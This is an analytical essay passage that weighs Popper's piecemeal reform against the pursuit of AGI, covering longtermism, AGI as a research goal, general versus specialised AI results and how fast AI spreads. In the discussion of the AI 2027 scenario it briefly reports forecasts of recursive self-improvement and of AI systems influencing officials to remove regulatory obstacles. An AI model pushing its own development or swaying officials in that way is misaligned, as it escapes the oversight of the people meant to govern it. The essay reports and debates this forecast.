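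Vaden Masrani (2020), in *Against longtermism*, objects that the two figures are not comparable, because researchers measured the effect of the malaria charity and somebody made up the effect of the AI grants. His collaborator Ben Chugg adds, in *Strong longtermism, irrefutability, and moral progress*, that the large estimate for the grants makes the conclusion almost impossible to refute. Even if the grants were a hundred times less effective than assumed, they would still save 1,000 lives, compared with the charity's three. One reader replied to Chugg that people can check how accurate a forecaster has been in the past, but admitted that such checks lose their meaning for very small probabilities, possibly for anything below one in a thousand. The donor example uses a probability of one in 100,000.

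Masrani also objects on mathematical grounds that the expected number of future lives is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no natural way to say what share of them ends in disaster. He compares this to an endless row of black and white balls, in which rearranging the row seems to change the proportion of black ones. Defenders of longtermism reply that the same argument would rule out ordinary forecasts. Someone might shout any whole number in the next minute, so the next minute also has infinitely many possible futures, yet people still make sensible estimates of whether it will rain. Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, also rejects the objection but agrees with Masrani that everyone should avoid utopianism.

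That worry comes straight from Popper's Brussels talk, which Masrani quotes at length. If longtermists used the quadrillion future people in the donor example to justify harming or abandoning people today, Popper's objection to sacrificing one generation for later ones would fully apply.

But preventing extinction is a different aim from building a paradise. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would be an evil in Popper's sense, and a reformer could fight it solely for the sake of people living now. Brennan argues that people who worry about AI mostly expect the danger within decades, so their real disagreement with Torres is about how likely it is. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, proposed in 2021 that their field separate the two aims. They complained that its leading framework, which they named the "techno-utopian approach",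 tied the study of extinction to a moral outlook that few people share.

Chugg's main argument is Popperian in substance, although he doesn't name Popper. He says people improve their morals and institutions by noticing and fixing what has gone wrong, and that the solutions bring new problems nobody could have predicted. No moral thinker before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour day. People who look past the next thousand years would therefore lose the feedback they learn from. Longtermists can answer that they care about present problems because solving them improves the future, and Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Chugg's objection is right about strong longtermism taken literally, but few people seem to live by it. He calls the parallel with authoritarian regimes weak, because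 nobody has yet put longtermism into practice.

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani later applied Popper's main argument against historicism, that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, to longtermist forecasts. Max Daniel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected that governments plan for the climate of 2100 and that forecasts about AI differ only in degree. Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends, and trends stop. This contrast is too sharp, because the climate of 2100 also depends on how much people emit, which no physical law fixes. Climatologists therefore forecast what would follow from various levels of emissions. Popper allowed such conditional forecasts, and longtermists could make them about AI over a few decades, but hardly over a million years.

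*The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, contains the nearest thing to a longtermist utopia. Ord wants humanity first to make itself safe from existential risks, then to work out which future would be best, in what he calls the Long Reflection, and only then to pursue it. Popper's planner, by contrast, settles on the ideal before acting. When Ord writes "The rest can wait", he means the later stages, not the relief of suffering, though Masrani repeats the phrase with alarm. But Ord does hope that the Long Reflection will produce a final answer about the best future, and Popper denied that any rational method could supply one.

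Longtermism also matters less to the developers' case than its critics suggest. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says that longtermist ethics justifies sacrifices now for a supposedly better future, and cites Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths as an example. But Andreessen was writing about car crashes and pandemics, which kill people today, and Amodei expects AI to bring cures within a decade or so. Developers can argue for AGI without mentioning the far future, and a longtermist who fears extinction has a reason to want AGI delayed.

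### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the idea of AGI to 1990s science fiction. They blame Vernor Vinge's novels and essays about the Singularity, a sudden moment when superhuman AI transforms the human condition. They argue that many of the people who built and funded today's AI believed in this myth, which is at least twenty years older than the language models that now seem to fulfil it. They think the real Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and has been much messier than the stories.

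Farrell and Shalizi see AI as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations between people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. A language model connects its users with the many people who wrote its training text. Like a market or a census, it makes a complicated world manageable by summarising it, but every summary leaves something out, and who gains depends on what it leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it at a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had supplied them.

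Their main example is bureaucracy, and their guides are Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Simon argued that people with limited knowledge and attention look for solutions that are good enough, since they cannot find the best ones. Lindblom argued that officials achieve much of their coordination by adjusting to one another rather than by following orders from the top. Farrell and Shalizi set these ideas against a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, which suggested that a single vast AGI system might carry out all of a bureaucracy's tasks. (Its writers warned that this could also reduce individual freedom.)

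Farrell and Shalizi object that officials must constantly choose between goods that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, a New Deal job-creation agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. Suppose one plan would give 10,000 people work this winter and create 2,000 lasting jobs, while another would give 4,000 people work this winter and create 9,000 lasting jobs. The second plan scores higher, by 13,000 to 12,000, if a winter job counts as much as a lasting one, but the first scores higher, by 17,000 to 15,000, if a winter job counts 1.5 times as much. A computer can work out that the plans tie when a winter job is worth seven-sixths of a lasting one, but it can't calculate what a winter job is worth to people who disagree about it.

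This argument doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. An AI system could propose a value, perhaps a wise one, but people who disagreed would have no neutral test of whether it was right. Popper thought science could not choose between ideal societies for the same reason. Farrell and Shalizi's other doubts are less secure. They say statistical models do well on average but badly in rare or new situations, and better models could reduce that weakness.

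They also concede that language models could partly join up what a large organisation knows, for instance by combining files in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and Washington. This weakens Popper's argument that planners cannot gather scattered knowledge, since a planner with such a tool would be less ignorant than he assumed. But the tool can only combine what people have recorded, and people who fear their rulers record falsehoods. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. AI would not have helped the planners, because it would have relied on the same false figures.

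### Did the expectation of AGI help cause the DOGE cuts?

Farrell and Shalizi claim that the myth of AGI has already influenced a government. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led at first, dismissed large numbers of federal employees and cut back or closed agencies. It also tried to use language models and AI agents for many kinds of government work. Farrell and Shalizi say that it often did this very badly, and that speculation about AGI helped inspire the project.

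Their most direct evidence is a single conversation. Shortly after Trump's re-election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing many experts would endanger national security. The person saw no problem, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

They also cite writers sympathetic to the idea. Hammond wrote in favour of "DOGEmaxing", in which software would take over much of the state. Dean Ball wrote that AI agents might let a president control the executive branch more completely than anyone had imagined. Shortly afterwards, he joined the White House and became the main drafter of its AI Action Plan.

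This is weak evidence that the idea caused the cuts. The conversation shows that one unnamed person near DOGE reasoned this way, and the articles show that the idea was circulating. Neither shows that anyone with authority cut a job because of it. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that the cuts had many overlapping causes, and American conservatives had wanted a smaller federal government for decades before language models existed. The closure of the foreign aid agency USAID fits that older aim better, since the administration ended most of the agency's programmes rather than handing them to machines. Internal documents that tied particular dismissals to forecasts of AGI would be much stronger evidence.

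Whatever its causes, the episode resembles something Popper feared. In *The Open Society* he discusses Plato's demand that philosopher-rulers wipe the canvas clean of existing institutions before they paint the new city. Popper objected that the painters and the institutions they depend on are part of the picture. A government that dismisses its experts before it has a working replacement takes a similar risk, because it loses the people who could tell it what has gone wrong.

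The likeness is only partial. DOGE made cuts to one branch of one government, and it published no description of the society that was supposed to follow. Some of its mistakes were also easy to see and reverse. In February 2025 the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons dismissed hundreds of employees, then tried within days to bring most of them back. The person who spoke to Farrell and Shalizi had no blueprint either, but was willing to let experienced staff go because of a predicted date for AGI.

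## Is it better to aim at AGI or at specific problems?

A critic can reject AGI as a goal without knowing what its founders believed. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a bad goal for researchers whatever their ideology. The paper was presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and its sixteen authors include staff of Google and Hugging Face. They call AGI a "north-star goal" because it guides much of the field, and they describe six traps that lead researchers to choose goals badly. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse, though each also occurs elsewhere in AI research.

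### The six traps

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they want the same thing | Journalists and advertisers write about AGI as if everyone agreed on its meaning, while researchers dispute what it would look like |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can refute | One team took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
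| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a goal as purely technical when it rests on political or ethical choices | "Universal intelligence", a mathematical measure of how capable any agent is |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt | Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks, which bring prestige but predict real-world performance poorly |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about its use | "Holistic" tests of AI often turn out to be bundles of separate tasks, which may not match what users need |
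| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and experts from other fields have no say in the goals | Companies sell tools for predicting crime or screening job applicants without adequate evidence that they work |

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's "universal intelligence" by the rewards it would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Someone has to decide to weight environments by simplicity rather than by usefulness to people, so the measure is less neutral than its mathematical form makes it look.

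The goal lottery can also make researchers neglect a good idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that AI companies once invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists, during the decades when the field neglected the neural networks behind today's models.

Generality debt matters most for the comparison with Popper. Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut saves time now but creates more work later. Developers can likewise take on generality debt by calling a system general and putting off deciding what it is for and how to tell whether it works. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from performing many tasks to coping with unfamiliar data, and a system could be general in one sense but not another.

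The evidence for the traps consists of examples. The paper does not compare groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that don't, so its claim that the goal itself makes bad science worse is plausible but unproven.

### Specific goals, many goals, more people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state specific scientific, engineering and social goals, so that others can judge whether each is worth pursuing. They should pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by dividing computing power more evenly among approaches instead of spending most of it on AGI. They should also let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results and the workers who label training data.

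This resembles piecemeal engineering, though the paper does not mention Popper or piecemeal reform. A specific goal gives researchers something to check the result against, each approach serves as a trial, and people affected by a system can report harms that its developers overlooked. But a specific goal does not by itself make a project piecemeal, because Popper's reformer starts from an evil that needs remedying. A company that wants teenagers to spend another hour a day on its app has a specific goal, but it is not trying to remedy an evil.

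Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also respond to the view that researchers should keep AGI as a goal but define it better. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a definition in 2023, with levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this kind of work may avoid some of the traps, and that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids more. They still have three objections. People often adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one large vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" attract hype however carefully they are defined. And researchers who pursue AGI often lose sight of what people need. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

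That suggestion weakens their case, because it is about as vague as OpenAI's mission. They reply that researchers have established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. This is true, but researchers could use the same methods on the products of a company that aims at AGI. Much therefore depends on whether someone sets a specific test before the company releases its system, which a company could do under either slogan.

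Many AI researchers also prefer more modest aims. In a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, according to *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article by one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors. That answer was easy to give because almost everyone favours an acceptable balance, and some who gave it may still want AGI eventually.

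### Is AGI too vague to be a goal?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to the concept of AGI itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), he argues that AGI is an unscientific construct, an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology and distracts from it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote his earlier description of AGI as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". If he is right, a law that applied only to AGI would be very hard to enforce, because no test could show that a company had built it.

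This doesn't mean that nobody should pursue AGI. Popper required scientific theories, not goals, to be testable, and he thought untestable ideas had sometimes guided good science. One of his examples was atomism, which philosophers proposed more than two thousand years before anyone could test it. Mueller's charge applies better to forecasts that AGI will arrive by a certain year, since nobody can check them without an agreed definition of AGI.

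Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also wants to drop the term "AGI", although she takes the prospect of far more advanced AI seriously. In a 2026 essay she compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When each AI system did one narrow job, such as reading postcodes, the term was useful because people could point towards the distant cloud and understand one another. Today's best models are inside the cloud, because they meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. AI is also much better at some tasks than at others, so it may satisfy one definition long before another.

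She recommends naming the milestone one has in mind and explaining why it would matter. Her examples include AI that does all AI research by itself, which could make progress much faster, and AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses. Others are AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips, and AI that is conscious. Each would call for different preparations.

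OpenAI has moved in this direction. Altman and Pachocki's goal of a system that can increasingly do AI research is close to one of Toner's milestones, and it is easier to measure than AGI. But the goal is still to build a capability rather than to solve a problem that someone suffers from.

### General ability as a means

The developers' best reply is that general ability is the most effective way to fight many evils at once. Someone who wants to relieve suffering can work on malaria, depression and crop failure separately, or build a tool that helps with all of them. Altman wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes this line as an example of utopian thinking. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* applies a similar idea to disease and poverty. The link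 between this argument and piecemeal reform is our own.

Popper's own remedies included general means, such as medical schools, whose founders cannot know which epidemics their graduates will face.

The developers' reply depends on how many problems a general system can solve and how much work each application still requires. Suppose that a specialised system costs $100 million for each problem, and that a general system costs $10 billion but can work on any of them. The general system is cheaper if it solves more than 100 problems. If adapting and testing it costs another $20 million per problem, which is roughly its generality debt, it saves only $80 million each time and has to solve more than 125.

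### What general models have done

The most striking results so far are in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that three days after the proof's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that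 had been open since the late 1970s.

Claude is a general model, which people also use to write software and letters, but it had help from Alpöge and from Lean, a tool made for exact reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A famous conjecture is also about as specific as a goal can be, because it has one precise statement and a computer can check whether a proof succeeds. The proofs show that general models can solve very hard problems that people have stated exactly, but not that they can reduce an evil, since nobody was suffering from the lack of a proof.

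Medicine is a better test of that. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in Science and announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a disease. A language model with the full case file reveals each finding only on request, and makes up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another model marks the diagnosis out of five, and a four or a five counts as correct because the treatment would be much the same as for the actual disease.

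In the Science study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. Doctors diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. The journal had published the cases, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases for a separate test because of this risk. Because the patients were simulated, the study couldn't show whether better diagnoses would have made anyone healthier.

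Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had published a study closer to medical practice in April, also in *Science*. Some of their experiments used real patients' records from Beth Israel's emergency department. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed the doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

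MAI-DxO itself is less specialised than it sounds. It makes one general language model play five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another looks for cheaper tests. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives scores on the hard cases with and without this extra layer:

| General model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 69% |
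| GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |

Most of the ability comes from the general model. GPT-5 alone did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the extra layer, and on the emergency cases the layer added little or nothing to either GPT model's accuracy. But GPT-5.5, the newer of the two, did worse than GPT-5 without the layer and best of all with it, so better general models have not made specialised design unnecessary. Microsoft said in 2025 that "AI doesn't face the trade-off" between a generalist's range and a specialist's depth (TechRepublic, *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*). Yet Sizov writes that the company is now working with the Mayo Clinic to train a healthcare model.

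### What specialised systems have done

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, shows how much a specialised system can achieve. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists otherwise have to determine the shape by experiment, which can take years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a biennial contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and researchers consider a score of around 90 comparable to experimental results. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

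AlphaFold can't diagnose a patient or write a letter. It is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, because DeepMind built it for one problem and outsiders set the test in advance. But few problems offer such good conditions. Biologists had spent almost fifty years filling a public archive with the protein structures on which DeepMind trained the system. AlphaFold also came from a company whose founders wanted to build AGI, so critics can't simply count it as a success for working on specific problems instead. The goal of AGI helped DeepMind attract money and staff, and nobody knows whether a company without that goal would have built AlphaFold as soon.

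Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026) reports that it came from Pharma.AI, a generative AI platform owned by the biotechnology company Insilico. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the kind of large trial on which regulators usually base approval. According to the financial news site Jinrongjie (2026), the researchers plan to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give them either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing which. They will compare how quickly the two groups lose lung capacity. An earlier trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so it is too soon to say how well the drug works.

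Pharma.AI designs drugs for many diseases, which makes it more general than AlphaFold and far less general than Claude. The trial will take 52 weeks for each patient whichever kind of AI proposed the molecule. General ability may help researchers find promising drugs faster, but they will still need to test each one on people.

None of these studies gave a general and a specialised system the same task, so they can't show which approach is better overall. They do support the developers on one important point, that a general model can serve a specific end well, sometimes with little adaptation. But GPT-5 outscored doctors on hard cases without being AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, so the results are mainly a reason to apply general models to particular evils. They justify going on to AGI only if still greater ability would bring gains worth the added risk. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash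 and GPT-5 suggests that greater ability would bring some gains, but it isn't evidence about the risk.

### What remains of the criticism

Someone still has to decide what to use a general system for, however capable it is. Medicine has institutions that do this. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will receive their usual care and those who consent will also consult MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This is a piecemeal experiment in Popper's sense, because the hospital can decline to adopt the system if it does badly. Microsoft and the hospital will be working off the generality debt for one use. The debt is largest where nobody has the job of checking the system. A teacher whose pupils write their essays with the same general model, for example, may have no comparable study to consult.

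The claim that AGI draws money and talent away from better projects is harder to establish. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of many companies, which gives the companies an advantage in setting the field's goals. But an investor who hopes to profit from machines that do most paid work would not necessarily have funded a malaria vaccine instead, and Insilico has still raised money by selling shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more alarmed by public spending on AGI. The objection is stronger there, because a government that subsidises data centres could have spent the money on hospitals. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and one who spends a year training language models can't spend it on protein chemistry. To show how much harm this does, critics would need examples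 of promising projects that lost staff or funding to AGI, and neither paper gives any.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a better argument for variety, based on the history of neural networks. Researchers can't be sure which approach will look best in twenty years, and if most of them pursue the same approach, they may again overlook a better one. This is a reason to keep working on other approaches, whether or not AGI is a good goal.

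Hanna and Bender mainly object that promises of AGI give people an excuse to neglect present needs. They report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said we shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change. Popper's objection to sacrifice applies directly, since people would suffer the effects of a warmer climate while waiting for a remedy that might never come. But the developers' reply doesn't require anyone to wait. A government can buy diagnostic software and still train nurses. The problem arises when someone gives AGI as a reason to stop doing what already works, as the person close to DOGE did when defending the dismissal of experts.

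Altman's condition of "good governance" is also harder to meet than it looks, because many evils persist even though people know how to reduce them. The measles vaccine, available since 1963, is cheap and effective, yet measles still kills around 100,000 people a year, most of them young children. Better AI might help health workers find the children they have missed, but it would not end the wars that keep vaccinators away or make governments pay for clinics. A government that waited for AGI before dealing with measles would let children die of a disease it can already prevent.

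## Would AI change society all at once or piece by piece?

If AI spreads as unevenly as the measles vaccine, which still hasn't reached every child after more than sixty years, AGI will not change everything at once, whatever its developers expect. This matters for the second mark, whole-society scope. Popper objected to rebuilding a whole society partly because nobody can learn much from an experiment that changes everything at once. The companies have no plan for society as a whole, but if their technology transformed every institution in the same few years, causes would be just as hard to trace. If it reached institutions one at a time, they could learn from one another.

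### The normal technology view

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. But they deny that a sufficiently capable AI would do this by itself. In their account, a better model changes society only through four stages, each of which limits how quickly change can happen. Narayanan traced software engineering through these stages in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at the ICML conference in July 2026.

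| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing power, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents, which use a model to write and correct programs | Unreliable models, and knowledge that organisations have never written down |
| Early use | Programmers first accept whatever an agent produces, then learn to supervise it | The time people need to change their habits |
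| Adaptation | Firms might make their own software instead of buying it (Narayanan's speculation) | Changes to organisations, training and law |

The gap between methods and products is wider than test scores suggest. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might always succeed at the same 70%, and a company could then give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. Narayanan said that none of the benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two agents. The team measured reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

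Where errors are dangerous, people have good reason to wait before adopting AI. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the disease.

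Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adaptation takes longest, drawing on the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification. Factories used to run on one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. The large gains came about forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, once owners had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

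Narayanan thinks this last stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), he and Kapoor divide a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance, and taking responsibility for faults. Agents have greatly reduced the time spent only on writing code, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work.

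Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by much less. Suppose a project takes 24 days, eight of them spent writing code, and an agent makes the writing eight times as fast. The project now takes 17 days, so a team can finish about 41% more projects. Even if the writing took no time at all, the team could finish only 50% more. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Lines of code are a crude measure of speed, but the 30% increase is close to the 41% in our example.

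Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better models alone won't shorten the rest of the work, because people must still decide what they want and take responsibility for the result. This is partly a recommendation as well as a forecast, because an employer who trusted an agent enough could skip much of the checking, and Narayanan and Kapoor want laws and professional norms to discourage that.

### Why AGI would not be like the atomic bomb

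If change has to pass through all four stages, no single laboratory achievement can set it off. Narayanan and Kapoor drew this conclusion in May 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded. Reaching that goal had immediate effects on the war and then on relations between states. If a company announced that it had built AGI, people would still argue about whether the system qualified, and businesses would still have just as much work to do before they could use it.

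OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by how much paid work it does better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a system would matter enormously, but they point out that this definition describes the state of the world as much as it describes a machine. For example, medical research includes experiments on people, and society decides who may run them, so no laboratory test could show that an AI system outperforms medical researchers at their whole job. People would learn that a system met the definition only after it had spread through the economy.

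Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it performs a given task, from its power to change the world, which depends on what people allow it to do. They think Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, along with ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if somebody lets it. They expect capabilities to keep rising but think people can still refuse to let AI act without oversight.

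The distinction is sound, but it means that change stays slow only if many people keep withholding permission. A factory that already has a capable agent could let it order materials by changing its policy, without any further invention.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, so rivals soon learn to match a new model, and a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it a few months before its rivals. This weakens the economic case for a race. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's proposal that democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

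### When AI speeds up AI research

The fullest reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The blogger Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who criticised Popper) wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* with other members of the group. They argue that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to adopt a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT today. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

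In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and objected to figures of this kind. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after those models came out.

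They had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a trick of the mind, but they later conceded that it had a real cause. People came to the internet gradually, as computers grew cheaper, whereas a new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of users on the day of its release. Even if most of them ignore it, they all have to decide at the same time whether to use it.

The AI Futures Project's main argument is that the AI companies themselves face few of the usual obstacles. They are lightly regulated, and their staff are expert users who can try each new model immediately. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each advance will speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In 2025 the group expected this to begin within two to ten years. The resulting systems could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials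 to cut red tape.

They might also need less experience to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor had used self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, as an example of how slowly AI improves where mistakes have serious consequences. Scott Alexander and his co-authors answer that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect a weakness of today's AI rather than a fixed limit. Their scenario also requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly, not the whole economy.

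Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. Even with a better model, people would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial. In a September 2025 restatement of their thesis, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was taking the companies' plans for it seriously, and said that his framework held "unless and until" something like it broke the historical pattern. But he denied that self-improving AI would automatically be humanlike, transform the economy or become superintelligent.

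If AI did half the work of AI research instantly, research would go twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the work instantly. The AI Futures Project expects AI's share to keep growing until little is left for people, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for human judgement, computing power and new data to keep a large part of the work slow.

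### Altman's gentle singularity

Neither side expects a sudden jump. Scott Alexander and his co-authors say they forecast continuous but very steep growth. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

Sam Altman describes the same rapid progress in more comforting terms. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but that the world was so far much less weird than one might expect. TechRadar quotes him as saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that in a few decades the gradual changes "will have amounted to something big". Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Fortune reported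 that by July 2026 Altman was thinking about what would come after superintelligence.

Smooth change can still be too fast for people to learn from. Steady growth of 3% a year doubles an economy in about 23 years, while steady growth of 20% a year, which Amodei hopes poor countries might reach, doubles it in under four. Popper's reformer needs time to see what one change did before the next one comes. A government that takes five years to study and amend its labour laws could keep up with the slower economy but not the faster one.

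### How fast the methods are improving

The first stage of the chain has moved very fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

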